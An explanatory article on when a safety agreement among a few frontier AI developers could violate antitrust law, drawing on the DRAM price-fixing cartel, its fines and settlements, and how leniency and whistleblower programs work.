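# What DRAM cartel cases teach about lawful safety coordination among a few AI developers

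## The question and the legal terms it needs

Antitrust law, called competition law in Europe and Britain, is the set of rules that keep rival businesses competing. Much of it concerns agreements between rivals. Two shops on the same street may independently charge the same price, but their owners may not agree to charge it. The best-known violation is a cartel, in which rivals secretly agree on prices, output or who serves which customers.

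Frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable AI models, compete for many of the same customers, but some of their leaders want to act together on safety. After Anthropic's chief executive called for a coordinated slowdown and the heads of rival companies publicly agreed, paying subscribers sued four developers in September 2026, alleging an illegal agreement (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

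Developers might agree to slow down, to test models the same way before release, to report dangerous failures to each other, or to turn away the same suspicious customers. When does an agreement like that break antitrust law?

### Why it matters that the sellers are few

The Federal Judicial Center's *Antitrust Law*, a guide from the research agency of the US federal courts, defines an oligopoly as a market with so few competitors that one firm's decisions on price and output could significantly affect the others. Firms in such a market can watch one another, which makes a shared promise much easier to keep. If one of four developers promised to hold a model back and then released it anyway, the other three would know almost at once. The promise would also cover nearly all of the supply, so customers who disliked the result would have no real alternative.

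Courts give that last point a lot of weight. In *NCAA v. Alston*, a case about limits on what colleges may give their student athletes, the U.S. Supreme Court (2021) contrasted the colleges with a joint venture of movers that had between 5.1 and 6% of its market. If the movers had cut back, competitors would have taken over the work, so a judge could quickly see that the venture was harmless. The colleges, however, dominated the market for top players, who had nobody else to sell their labor to.

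A promise among all the frontier developers looks much more like the colleges' case than the movers' case. The developers would presumably answer that other companies sell somewhat weaker models that would be good enough for many customers. That is an argument about how to define the market, and it can decide a case.

American officials measure market concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding up the results, as the Congressional Research Service's *Antitrust Law* (2025) explains. They presume a merger unlawful if it would push the sum above 1,800 and raise it by more than 100. Six equal firms produce a sum of about 1,667, five produce 2,000 and four produce 2,500. The threshold applies to mergers, not to promises between firms, but American enforcers already expect competition problems in a market with four or five sellers.

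### Section 1 and its two elements

The central provision is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a federal statute of 1890. It declares illegal every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade or commerce among the several States" (FindLaw, *15 U.S.C. § 1*). The Supreme Court has long read these words to cover only unreasonable restraints. A literal reading would outlaw much ordinary business, since any contract binds its parties. A plaintiff must prove that the defendants made an agreement and that it restrained trade unreasonably.

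An agreement doesn't have to be signed. The Supreme Court's classic test is a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". The Federal Judicial Center guide explains this as an exchange of assurances, in which each firm commits to price a certain way if the others do. Firms can give these assurances in words, or a court can infer them from a course of dealing. Members need not share a motive, and a company that joined under pressure generally still counts as a member. A developer would therefore gain little by showing that it joined a safety pledge reluctantly, or that it acted out of conscience while the others acted for profit.

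Section 1 does not prohibit independent decisions, even when rivals knowingly do the same thing at the same time. According to Huamani, the subscribers suing over the slowdown do not object to a company deciding by itself to slow down for safety.

### How courts judge a restraint

Once a plaintiff has proved an agreement, the court has to choose how closely to examine it, and for a safety promise that choice could decide the case.

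The **per se rule** makes some agreements illegal whatever their reasons or effects. The guide to the antitrust laws from the FTC (the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies) lists the clear cases as agreements between rivals to fix prices, divide markets or rig bids. A price fixer cannot argue that the price was fair. The rule typically covers only agreements between competitors, and a promise among developers would be such an agreement. But judges are supposed to use the rule sparingly. In *Alston*, the U.S. Supreme Court told them to wait until they have "considerable experience with the type of restraint at issue" and can predict with confidence that they would strike it down almost every time. Courts have next to no experience with joint promises about testing AI models, but they have plenty with promises to produce less, and a plaintiff will describe a slowdown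 as a promise to produce less.

Most other agreements come under the **rule of reason**, which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. *Ohio et al. v. American Express Co. et al* (2018), a U.S. Supreme Court case, lays out the usual procedure. In an invented example, four developers agree that none of them will release a new model until outsiders have tested it for a month, and their subscribers sue.

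1. The subscribers must prove that the rule does substantial harm to competition. They can show the harm directly, through reduced output, higher prices or lower quality. Or they can show that the developers have market power and add some evidence that the rule hurts competition.
2. If they manage that, the developers must offer a procompetitive reason for the rule, meaning one that makes the market work better for customers. "Businesses buy more AI when they can trust the testing" might do. Safety for its own sake is a much harder sell, because the Court has refused to let social aims excuse a restraint.
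3. The subscribers can still win by showing that the developers could reasonably get the same benefit in a way that restricts competition less. Perhaps each company could publish its test results and pick its own release date.

Most plaintiffs never prove the harm. *Alston* cites a brief by 65 professors, which counted 897 rule-of-reason cases since 1977 and found that courts disposed of 809 for that reason. The athletes did prove it, partly because the college association hardly disputed the point. The trial court then struck down the caps on education-related benefits such as graduate scholarships and tutoring. It left in place the limits on payments unrelated to education, reasoning that professional-level cash might blur the line between college and professional sport and put off fans. A court could likewise strike down some clauses of a safety agreement and uphold others.

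Under *Alston*, defendants also need not have chosen the least restrictive option imaginable, because a skilled lawyer can nearly always think of a less restrictive one.

Courts sometimes shorten this analysis to a **quick look**. They developed it to condemn obviously harmful restraints. The plaintiff could skip the detailed proof of harm, and the defendants had to justify themselves straight away. In *Alston* the Court said a quick look can also be enough to approve a restraint that plainly cannot hurt competition. Christopher Leslie's *Disapproval of Quick-Look Approval* (2022) calls this version the "evil doppelganger" of the original and objects that it lets defendants escape liability and even trials. The details remain unsettled, as the Congressional Research Service (2024) has noted. Given what the Court said about people with nowhere else to go, frontier developers should not count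 on fast approval, which is less likely than fast condemnation.

### Who can enforce the law, and what a violation costs

The Justice Department enforces the Sherman Act directly, in civil and criminal cases. The FTC enforces it indirectly through the FTC Act, because every violation of the Sherman Act also violates the FTC Act. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs who have suffered a loss can also sue, and most states have antitrust statutes of their own. A developer with the current administration's support could therefore still be sued by states or private plaintiffs.

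The maximum criminal penalty is a $100 million fine for a corporation, and a $1 million fine and ten years in prison for an individual. A court can raise those fines to as much as twice what the conspirators gained or twice what their victims lost. Samsung agreed to pay $300 million for its part in the memory cartel, according to the Department of Justice's *Samsung Agrees to Plead Guilty and to Pay $300 Million Criminal Fine* (2005).

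However, the Department of Justice's *Antitrust Statutes*, a chapter of the manual for federal prosecutors, generally reserves criminal charges for per se offenses such as price fixing, bid rigging and market allocation. Executives who publish a safety pledge that does not cover prices or customers probably face little risk of prison and should worry more about civil liability.

A private plaintiff who wins recovers treble damages, which are three times the proven loss, plus the costs of the suit and a reasonable attorney's fee. The plaintiff can also ask for an order ending the practice, which for a safety agreement could matter as much as the money. If the government has already won its own case, that judgment is prima facie evidence for private plaintiffs, meaning it stands unless the defendant rebuts it.

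Each defendant is also liable for the entire loss. In *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a company that pays has no right of contribution, so it cannot make the others cover their shares. Suppose four developers with equal sales reach an unlawful agreement that costs their customers $500 million. Trebling raises the damages to $1.5 billion, and the plaintiffs can collect all of it from one company whose own customers lost $125 million.

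Companies that opposed contribution in that case valued the deterrent effect of not allowing it, because anyone tempted to join a conspiracy would be playing "Russian roulette". The opinion also mentions the worry that severe penalties deter firms from legitimate agreements. This matters for AI safety because a cautious company lawyer who weighs a harmless plan for joint testing against the $1.5 billion may well reject the plan.

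Only direct purchasers, who buy straight from the alleged violator, can sue for the federal damages. A "bright-line rule" that Justia quotes from the Supreme Court's 2019 decision in *Apple v. Pepper* bars such suits by indirect purchasers, who are two or more steps down the chain. Someone who pays an AI developer for a subscription is a direct purchaser, while most people who buy memory get it inside a computer and are indirect purchasers.

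### What memory chips can and cannot teach

DRAM, or dynamic random-access memory, is the chip that holds a computer's working data. A few companies make nearly all of it, and the industry has faced repeated antitrust cases. Several makers pleaded guilty to fixing prices around the turn of the century, and buyers have since accused the industry of coordinating again. AI developers now depend on DRAM too, because AI accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked DRAM.

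The DRAM industry is useful because it supplies both kinds of case. In one, the companies confessed to an agreement. In the others, plaintiffs could see sellers moving together and had to persuade a judge that they had agreed to do so. The rulings in those cases show where judges drew the line between parallel conduct and agreement in a market with very few sellers.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. One maker's DRAM chip can largely stand in for another's of the same type, so the makers compete mostly on price, and an agreement on price removes most of the competition. AI models differ in what they can do and how well they do it, so a promise about testing would leave developers plenty to compete over, which helps their legal case. Damages would also be harder to work out. An overcharge on memory is a price difference multiplied by a quantity, but it's not obvious how to value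 the improvements that a slowdown kept from subscribers.

The DRAM cartel was also secret. The Department of Justice charged Samsung with meeting its competitors to agree on prices for particular customers, quoting those prices, and exchanging sales figures to check that everyone kept to the agreement. AI executives, by contrast, have used essays and social media posts to discuss slowing down. Openness is a poor legal defense, even though it makes them look much less guilty. The college association in *Alston* had public rules and still lost. If anything, a public agreement helps the plaintiff, who doesn't have to prove that it exists.

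Finally, nobody argued that fixing DRAM prices improved safety, so the price-fixing pleas are almost no help in deciding whether a good purpose can justify an agreement. The useful precedents are cases involving engineers, lawyers and college athletes.

### The order of the questions

Someone judging a proposed safety commitment can take the questions in this order:

1. Is there an agreement, or has each company made its own decision while watching the others?
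2. If there is an agreement, which rule would a court apply to it, and can a safety reason defend it under that rule?
3. What may the companies tell one another while they carry it out, including about their customers?
4. Does any legal protection apply, for instance for standards bodies and research ventures, or because a government approved or ordered the arrangement?

If the answer to question 1 is that there is no agreement, there is no Section 1 problem. Otherwise the remaining questions all matter, because even an agreement with a good justification can still create legal problems through what the companies share under it. European and British law address many of the same questions but answer some of them differently from American law.

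## What the memory makers did from 1998 to 2002 and what it cost them

Four memory makers pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing the price of DRAM. A fifth, Micron, avoided prosecution by confessing early. In 2010, European officials found that ten producers had taken part. Because so many companies confessed, the case offers a rare inside view of how an agreement between rivals works.

### How the cartel worked

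The cartel concentrated on large computer makers. The US Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2005) with Samsung names six in the United States: Dell, Hewlett-Packard, Compaq, IBM, Apple and Gateway. Each bought memory in bulk and could easily switch between producers. A Samsung salesperson about to quote Dell a price therefore wanted to know what Hynix and Infineon would quote.

The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2006) of two Samsung executives and one from Hynix lists the same methods as the charge against Samsung: agreeing on prices, quoting customers prices to match, and exchanging sales figures to check compliance. It also alleges that the conspirators involved their subordinates and hid their contacts with competitors.

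Most of these contacts involved only two companies at a time, according to *Antitrust* (2010), the European Commission's announcement of its decision. They went on for roughly four years and, according to the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), intensified in the days before the makers submitted bids to their biggest customers.

The information then spread inside each company. The US Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2004) with one of Micron's regional sales managers describes weekly conference calls in which the managers recommended prices for the major computer makers and discussed what competitors would charge the same customers in upcoming negotiations. Young Woo Lee, a Samsung sales director in Germany, admitted passing rivals' prices to superiors and colleagues for use in American sales. His own customers were in Europe, but his *Plea Agreement* (2006) with the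 Department still called for seven months in prison.

In an e-mail on November 26, 2001, Kathy Radford, a Micron manager, described efforts by Infineon and Samsung to raise the price of DDR, then a new type of DRAM. She reported a consensus among suppliers that "if Micron makes the move, all of them will do the same". Prices rose over the following months. Pinsent Masons' *Memory chip makers in EU price fixing probe* quotes the passage from an FTC judge's decision in another case. Micron's spokesman told IT World Canada that the FTC case had nothing to do with the price-fixing investigation, and worried that people would take the e-mail out of context.

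Three days after that e-mail, Compaq held an online auction for memory. According to the indictment, the makers had agreed to rig it, either by not bidding or by bidding deliberately high. The US Department of Justice's *Japanese Company Agrees To Plead Guilty To Participating In DRAM Price-Fixing Conspiracy* (2006) recounts that in March 2002 Elpida and another maker divided up a Sun Microsystems order in advance and submitted "complementary" bids, which are bids meant to lose.

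### A market that made collusion easy and hard to sustain

Samsung, Hynix, Infineon and Micron controlled roughly 70% of the American market, according to Circuits Assembly's *Major DRAM Makers Sued for Price Fixing*, so a salesperson could learn most of what mattered by calling a few competitors. A parallel lawsuit over SRAM (static random-access memory), a related chip that some of the same companies sold, helps explain why memory suits a cartel. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Cypress' Motion for Summary Judgment or Partial Summary Judgment* (2010) summarizes reports by the buyers' experts, who said that a new plant takes a lot of time and money to build, which keeps newcomers away, and that customers keep buying when prices rise.

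Other conditions worked against the cartel, above all the collapse in DRAM prices in 2001. Samsung also added a lot of capacity during the conspiracy, and a company with many chips to sell has a strong reason to quote slightly less than it promised. As prices fell, the makers agreed to slow the decline. According to Samsung's plea, this worked "with varying levels of effectiveness", though at other times they managed to raise prices. Jim Handy, an analyst quoted in E-Commerce Times' *States Sue Chip Makers for Price Fixing*, found it ironic that prices fell below cost during the conspiracy.

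It is hard to tell how much of the trouble came from cheating. Neither Samsung's plea nor the indictment identifies a company that broke an agreement. But the makers checked one another's sales, which they probably would not have done if they had trusted one another. The SRAM record shows that undercutting annoyed them. In 1998 a senior Samsung manager complained that Cypress, a smaller rival, must be "dum [sic] or non-profit organization" to sell so cheaply. Cypress denied being part of any agreement, so its low prices may have been ordinary competition.

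The buyers also had some power. A computer maker that spends heavily on memory can threaten to take its order elsewhere, and an online auction like Compaq's forces sellers to bid against each other, so the cartel had to rig the auction to protect its prices. Large buyers also notice when sellers move together. Michael Dell, Dell's founder, complained when DDR prices went up.

Another analyst quoted by E-Commerce Times, Dean McCarron, thought the scheme had probably had a fairly small effect on prices. He may well be right, but under the per se rule a price-fixing agreement is illegal even if it barely changes prices.

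### The American fines and prison terms

The companies' fines totaled $729 million. The table draws on the US Department of Justice's *Sixth Samsung Executive Agrees to Plead Guilty* (2007) and the department's earlier announcements.

| Company | Plea deal announced | Fine | Executives who agreed to prison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infineon (Germany) | September 2004 | $160 million | 4, for four to six months |
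| Hynix (South Korea) | April 2005 | $185 million | 4, for five to eight months |
| Samsung (South Korea) | October 2005 | $300 million | 6, for seven to 14 months |
| Elpida (Japan) | January 2006 | $84 million | 1, for seven months |

Each of these executives also agreed to a $250,000 fine. Il Ung Kim, a marketing vice president at Samsung, received the 14-month term, the longest that any foreign defendant had accepted for price fixing in the United States. Prosecutors made separate non-prosecution agreements with NEC and Hitachi, which had combined their DRAM businesses to form Elpida.

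The US Department of Justice's *Joint Sentencing Memorandum* (2005) shows how the parties arrived at Samsung's fine. The federal sentencing guidelines start at 20% of the sales the conspiracy affected. Samsung had sold about $1.2 billion of DRAM to the six computer makers, so the starting point was $240 million. Samsung's culpability score then set a multiplier between 1.6 and 3.2, giving a range of $384 million to $768 million. Prosecutors agreed to a fine below that range because Samsung promised documents and witnesses from outside the United States, where American subpoenas could not reach them.

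The Sherman Act's cap for this conduct was $10 million, well below today's, so prosecutors had to rely on the alternative limit of twice the gain or loss from the crime. Samsung's $300 million fine therefore required a gain or loss of at least $150 million. Samsung agreed not to contest the calculation, and no court tested it.

By April 2007 prosecutors had charged 18 people, but only one went before a jury: Gary Swanson, a senior sales executive at Hynix's American subsidiary. May (2008) reported in *Mistrial Declared in DRAM Price Fixing Suit Against Executive* that the jurors twice told the court they could not agree, and the judge declared a mistrial in March 2008. The Justice Department then dropped the charges, according to Ernst (2008) in *No 2nd Trial For Exec In DRAM Price-Fixing Suit*. Young Bae Rha, a Samsung executive, was still at large in 2007. The mistrial casts little doubt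 on the cartel itself, which the companies had admitted, but it shows that proving one person's part in it to a jury can be difficult.

### The notebooks of a Micron sales manager

Around June 17, 2002, a grand jury subpoenaed Micron for documents about contacts between competitors. Alfred Censullo, Micron's regional manager for upstate New York, who sold memory to IBM's server division, had been taking notes on the weekly conference calls. After learning of the subpoena, he added words, phrases and symbols to change what the notes meant. He also tore out 14 pages on which the alterations were visible to the naked eye, and at first withheld them.

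Censullo pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice, which carried a maximum of ten years in prison, and received six months of home detention. The notes probably became more damaging after Censullo altered them, because prosecutors could argue that Censullo knew what they showed.

### Micron did not plead guilty

The only companies the Justice Department charged with fixing prices were Samsung, Hynix, Infineon and Elpida. Press reports often wrongly include Micron. eWeek's *Samsung to Pay Up in Chip Price-Fixing Case* (2005) listed it among the companies the department had accused, and Tech Monitor included it among the makers hit in a case with $731 million in fines.

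Micron received leniency, under which the first cartel member to confess and cooperate avoids prosecution and fines. The Washington State Office of the Attorney General's *States Seek Relief for Consumers Harmed by Alleged Price-Fixing Conspiracy* describes the deal as cooperation "in exchange for amnesty from federal criminal charges".

Micron was not convicted of price fixing, but it was not innocent. CRN's *Thirty-Four States Sue DRAM Companies* reports that the company admitted wrongdoing. One of its managers pleaded guilty to a crime, and Micron later paid to settle civil claims. These facts make it easy to assume that Micron was convicted. Even NAAG's summary of the states' lawsuit says that most of the defendants pleaded guilty, when only three of the seven companies had done so.

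### The European decision

Micron went to the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, on August 29, 2002, about ten weeks after the American subpoena, and received conditional immunity that December. *Putting the Settlement Procedure into Practice*, a set of slides by Commission official Kris Dekeyser (2010), gives the timeline. The Commission raided no offices and built its case on what the companies told it. Five more companies applied for leniency between December 2003 and February 2006.

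On May 19, 2010, the European Commission issued a decision against Micron, Samsung, Hynix, Infineon, NEC, Hitachi, Mitsubishi, Toshiba, Elpida and Nanya. It fined all of them except Micron, for a total of about €331 million. The largest fines were €145.7 million for Samsung, €56.7 million for Infineon and €51.5 million for Hynix.

The Commission cut Infineon's fine by 45% for cooperating, Hynix's by 27%, and those of Samsung, Elpida and NEC by 18%. Every fined company received a further 10% reduction for settling. This was the Commission's first cartel settlement, a procedure in which companies acknowledge liability in return for a faster case and a smaller fine. The decision still came almost eight years after Micron's application.

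The European list includes Toshiba, Mitsubishi and Nanya, which never faced criminal charges in the United States. A company that avoids charges in one jurisdiction may still be penalized in another for its part in the same cartel.

### The civil settlements

The Justice Department did not ask the court to make Samsung compensate its customers, because private lawsuits were already seeking several times the buyers' losses. Infineon had begun negotiating with its computer-maker customers before it pleaded guilty, according to Semiconductor Digest (2004).

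State governments also sued. New York filed its own case in July 2006, and 34 other states filed together in San Francisco. Some sued on behalf of people who had bought computers rather than chips. Prosecutors argued that computer makers had passed the cost on by charging more or installing less memory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *N.Y. Sues Chip Makers Over Pricing*. The court dismissed some of the claims for these indirect purchasers. Samsung and Winbond, a Taiwanese maker, settled for $113 million in 2007. In 2010 the remaining companies agreed to pay $173 million, to refrain from price fixing and to train their employees in the law. Micron was among them, according to Legal Newsline's *Thirty-three states settle computer chip suit*, even though it had immunity from prosecution.

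Sun Microsystems, whose order Elpida had admitted rigging, sued together with the computer company Unisys. A judge dismissed their complaint in April 2007 because it was not specific enough, according to *Not Enough Memory in DRAM Suit* (Mark, 2007).

### Why the dates differ

The states alleged that the conspiracy began in January 1998. The European Commission dated the cartel from July 1, 1998, and the American charges against Samsung and Elpida start on April 1, 1999. Infineon admitted to taking part from July 1, 1999. All of these periods end in June 2002, and those in the criminal charges end on about June 15, two days before the subpoena reached Micron. The contacts presumably stopped because of the investigation.

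The announcements don't explain why their dates differ. One likely reason is that the authorities were describing different conduct in different places. The American case concerned an agreement to fix prices for certain computer makers. The Commission's case covered sales in Europe and a network of secret information sharing that, in Dekeyser's summary, amounted to price coordination. EU law forbids "concerted practices" as well as agreements, so the Commission could probably count early contacts that an American prosecutor would have struggled to present as a price-fixing agreement.

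The other reason is that pleas are negotiated. A guilty plea covers what a defendant is willing to admit and what prosecutors think they could prove beyond a reasonable doubt. Infineon (2004) described its plea as being to "a single and limited charge". The states were making civil allegations, which have a lower standard of proof, so they could reach further back.

If AI developers shared sensitive plans for a year before signing a safety pledge, a European regulator might date the violation from the first exchange.

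### Comparing the cartel with a safety promise

The DRAM cartel was plainly illegal because the companies agreed on prices. It was no defense that Samsung had expanded its output or that prices were often falling, since even an agreement to slow a price decline was a crime. A promise among AI developers to run the same tests for dangerous capabilities is very different because it does not involve prices. But if a careless clause committed the developers to recovering the cost of the tests through an identical surcharge, they would be fixing part of the price, and the DRAM guilty pleas would be strong precedent against them.

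The DRAM case can't settle how a court would treat an agreement to limit output that was justified on safety grounds. The states accused the memory makers of agreeing to reduce production, which is the closest thing in the record to an agreement among AI developers to slow down. But that claim ended in settlements, and the criminal charges were about prices and rigged bids.

Secrecy mattered because it showed that the people involved knew they were doing something wrong. In the SRAM case, a Cypress manager who had written up a rival's figures told a colleague it might be best not to save them to a hard disk. Developers sometimes have decent reasons for confidentiality, such as keeping a newly discovered way to misuse a model from spreading. A sensible check is whether they would be comfortable showing the complete minutes to an antitrust enforcer. They should also keep the minutes, since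 Censullo's notebooks show what can happen when someone alters the record afterwards.

A serious safety promise looks most like the cartel in how it is monitored. The memory makers checked one another's sales because each had a reason to cheat. Developers who promised to hold back a model would have a similar reason to cheat and would want a similar check. The difference is that safety test results reveal little about what a company will charge, while sales to named customers reveal a great deal.

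Information about capacity is riskier to share than it looks. The Samsung manager who ran SRAM marketing cared more about rivals' production volumes than their prices, because volumes showed whether prices were about to move. For AI developers, the nearest equivalents are probably computing capacity and release dates, which someone checking whether developers had slowed down would also ask for.

Meeting for technical purposes does not protect competitors from antitrust claims. Several SRAM makers in a consortium for a chip standard also exchanged revenue figures and sales capacities at its technical meetings. Cypress's engineering representative forwarded these to the executives who set prices. The judge let the buyers' case against Cypress go forward without deciding whether the company had joined a conspiracy. A safety forum could easily become a channel for similar information if the engineers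 who attend it report to whoever sets prices.

The DRAM case was easy to explain, and the harm fairly easy to estimate, because the harmed buyers were identifiable. Prosecutors could name six companies and add up their purchases. Nobody could draw up a comparable list for a joint testing rule, because any harm would reach all customers as a delay or a slightly higher price.

A shared list of suspicious customers would be different. It has nothing to do with price, and the safety reason for it may be excellent, but every company the developers wrongly put on it would know exactly who had turned it away and what business it had lost as a result.

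## How leniency programs turn one member against the rest

The Justice Department has offered leniency since the early 1990s, and Micron avoided a criminal fine through it. Leniency gives cartel members a reason to fear each other even when no outsider suspects them, because the member that confesses escapes punishment and supplies the evidence against the rest.

### How a company confesses

The current rules are in chapter *7-3.000* of the Justice Department's manual for prosecutors. A company first asks the department's Antitrust Division for a marker, which holds its place in line while its lawyers find out what happened. It must identify itself and the product or industry, and report that it has found some sign of a criminal antitrust violation. While one company holds the marker, no other applicant can get one for the same conspiracy. Once the company has supplied enough information,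 the Division sends a conditional leniency letter. The final letter normally comes only after the investigation and any prosecutions are over.

A company is safest if it confesses before the Division has begun an investigation or heard about the conduct from anyone else, because the Division promises "Type A" leniency to every such applicant that meets the conditions. A company that comes later can still get "Type B" leniency, but only if it is the first to qualify and the Division does not yet have evidence likely to convict it. The Division must also decide that leniency would not be unfair to others, which depends on the company's role, its criminal history and how late it applied.

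In both cases the company itself must admit wrongdoing; confessions by a few employees are not enough. It must cooperate throughout, make its best efforts to compensate victims, and improve its compliance program. It must not have forced anyone to join, and it must clearly not have been the leader or originator. It must also have reported the violation promptly after discovering it, a condition the Division added in April 2022, according to Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Antitrust Division Updates Leniency Policy, Highlighting Prompt Reporting Requirement* (2022). A company that discovers a cartel and waits to confess until the danger grows now risks losing leniency.

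Under Type A leniency, the Division will not charge current directors, officers and employees who cooperate fully. Under Type B, it decides whether to protect them. A former executive has no automatic protection under either type but can apply alone for individual leniency, which is available only if the Division doesn't already know about the conduct.

Leniency covers only the antitrust crime, so prosecutors could still charge Alfred Censullo, the Micron sales manager who altered his notebooks, with obstruction of justice. Micron probably applied for leniency after the June 2002 subpoena, in which case it needed what is now Type B leniency. The policy then in force was the Justice Department's *Corporate Leniency Policy* of 1993, which the department has since rescinded.

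### The reduction in civil damages

A company with leniency can still face lawsuits from its customers, as Micron did. Until 2004, such a company also owed them treble damages and could end up paying for its rivals' overcharges. Congress found that this discouraged confessions, according to Winston & Strawn's *A Report from the Trenches on the Litigation Hazards of ACPERA*. It responded with the Antitrust Criminal Penalty Enhancement and Reform Act of 2004 (ACPERA).

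The act limits what plaintiffs can recover from a successful applicant to the actual damages on its own sales. The limit also covers claims under similar state laws, according to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 7a–1*. The applicant avoids treble damages and liability for the other members' sales, while the other members remain liable for the rest. In return, it must help the plaintiffs with facts, documents and witnesses, and the judge decides whether it has done enough.

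A company deciding whether to confess can't be certain how much leniency will save it. Winston & Strawn pointed out that no court had yet interpreted "actual damages" or decided which sales count as the applicant's.

### A worked example with the DRAM fines

Hynix paid a $185 million fine. Suppose its managers had thought there was a 30% chance that a rival would confess. The expected fine for staying silent would have been 30% of $185 million, or $55.5 million, before private damages. If Hynix had confessed first, they would have expected it to pay no fine.

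Each additional member is another company that might confess. If each rival independently has a 30% chance of confessing, the chance that all n rivals stay silent is 0.7ⁿ.

| Rivals who could confess | Chance that at least one does | Expected fine for staying silent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | $55.5 million |
| 2 | 51% | $94.4 million |
| 3 | 66% | $121.5 million |
| 4 | 76% | $140.6 million |
| 9 | 96% | $177.5 million |

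Four of Hynix's rivals confessed to American prosecutors or received leniency, and the European decision covered nine. Small doubts about each rival add up, so a manager who was 91.5% sure that each of four rivals would stay silent would still have faced a 30% chance that at least one would confess.

Real companies don't decide independently. One subpoena can frighten all of them in the same week. But if every member is confident that the others will stay silent, none has much reason to confess, and the cartel can last for years. The DRAM contacts went on for roughly four years, so the companies presumably thought a confession was much less likely than 30%, or expected to earn more from the cartel than they were risking.

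Private damages change the calculation. Suppose, to invent a figure, that Hynix's own customers had lost $100 million. If Hynix stayed silent and a rival confessed, it would owe the $185 million fine plus $300 million in treble damages, or $485 million. (It could owe far more if plaintiffs collected the other members' shares from it.) If the chance of a rival confessing is 30%, silence has an expected cost of $145.5 million. Confessing would cost a certain $300 million in damages without ACPERA, which is more than silence, but only $100 million with it, which is less. On these figures, confessing becomes cheaper than silence when the chance of a rival confessing exceeds about 62% without the act, or about 21% with it.

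### The European version

The European Commission's 2002 Leniency Notice also gave full immunity from fines to the first company to reveal a cartel. Micron had to apply separately in Europe and was still first there even though the American investigation had begun. A company under investigation in one country therefore needs to check quickly whether it can still be first elsewhere.

The European system rewards companies that come second or third more clearly than the American system does. In the DRAM case, the leniency reductions shrank in the order in which the European Commission lists the applications, from Infineon to Hynix to Samsung. The published fines are consistent with the Commission adding each leniency reduction to the 10% settlement discount. On that calculation, Infineon's fine started at €126 million, and its 45% leniency reduction saved it €56.7 million, the same amount it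 paid. In the United States, a company that misses leniency has to negotiate a discount as part of a guilty plea, as Samsung did.

The Commission fines companies and cannot imprison people, so its immunity program doesn't need to protect employees as the American one does. An executive who helps a company win immunity in Brussels could still face prosecution in the United States.

### Rewards for individual whistleblowers

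In 2025 the Justice Department began offering money to individuals who report antitrust crimes. The first reward, $1 million, came in January 2026 and is described in the department's *Antitrust Division and U.S. Postal Service Make First-Ever Whistleblower Payment*. The case involved EBLOCK, an online auction platform for used vehicles, which had bought a company whose employees were rigging bids and did not act immediately to stop them. EBLOCK agreed to pay a $3.28 million fine.

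Rewards range from 15 to 30% of the money collected, so this one was about the maximum. A whistleblower qualifies only if the fines or other recoveries reach $1 million. On a fine the size of Samsung's $300 million, the reward would be between $45 million and $90 million, much more than most sales managers could earn by staying loyal.

King & Spalding's *The Antitrust Division's New Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026), by a former Division official who helped launch the program, explains that tips after the first can also earn rewards. An employee can qualify after the Division has opened an investigation, such as by explaining coded language or identifying another participant, and several people can share a reward. Employees who report internally first and go to the Division within 120 days are credited with the date of their internal report. An internal complaint can therefore start a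 120-day period that the company doesn't control.

Employees will probably lose the chance of a reward once their company obtains a leniency marker, because they may then have a duty to cooperate. This gives the company another reason to hurry. Employees who took part in the cartel also have reason to hurry, since an individual can receive both leniency and a reward. The Division grants leniency to only one organization or individual per conspiracy, so an employee who applies first could leave the company without it.

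In *Old Crime, New Code*, a 2026 speech, Daniel Glad, who leads criminal antitrust enforcement, described this as a second race, "insider against company". He warned that a company could lose its chance of leniency while its general counsel was still scheduling a meeting. The incentives are real, although officials have an interest in making companies nervous and one $1 million payment is not much of a track record.

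The program depends on postal laws, so the crime needs some connection to the U.S. Mail. In the EBLOCK case, it was enough that the conspirators had mailed some documents, and King & Spalding regards the requirement as a formality. It might still be a problem in a case involving AI developers, because they presumably send each other very little by mail.

Leniency itself has changed less. The Justice Department updated its *Leniency Policy* page in November 2025, but the policy there dates from March 2024. The department also revised its model letters in April and October 2025. In March 2026 it adopted its first department-wide policy on companies that report their own crimes, but that policy excludes antitrust, as Cleary Gottlieb's *DOJ Releases First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) explains. Glad welcomed the exclusion because a company can now use leniency for a cartel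 and the new policy for a related fraud.

### Does leniency deter cartels?

Researchers cannot count undiscovered cartels, so they cannot compare the total number before and after a leniency program begins. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, modeled how cartels behave and tested the model's predictions against every American indictment and similar charge over a 20-year period that included the 1993 policy. Cases should jump soon after a program starts if it improves detection, and later fall below their old level if it also discourages new cartels. The results were consistent with both effects.

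The evidence is decent but depends on the model. Other changes in enforcement, such as larger fines or more attention to international cartels, could produce some of the same pattern.

Levenstein and Suslow studied more than 500 price-fixing cartels that the Justice Department prosecuted between 1961 and 2013. They found that the stronger amnesty policy had no significant effect on when cartels broke up, though it had some association with fewer cartels forming. Cartels were more likely to collapse when real interest rates were high, presumably because members cared less about future profits. If leniency worked mainly by making members betray one another, its effect on breakups should be easier to find, so perhaps it mostly discourages cautious executives from starting cartels.

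The timing of confessions also suggests that leniency reveals fewer hidden cartels than its reputation implies. Marx, Mezzetti and Marshall estimated that 80 to 90% of American applications came after the Justice Department had started an investigation. In Europe, more than half of the successful first applicants applied after officials had raided company offices, and over three quarters applied after the cartel had collapsed. Micron also applied after an investigation had begun. Leniency may still be very useful to prosecutors at that stage, because they need witnesses and documents to prove a secret agreement.

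In laboratory experiments, leniency has generally made cartels less likely to form, although in some experiments the cartels that did form charged higher prices. Data from 1990 to 2003 show no sign that the European Union's first leniency program, adopted in 1996, made collusion harder, but they end too soon to test the 2002 notice that replaced it.

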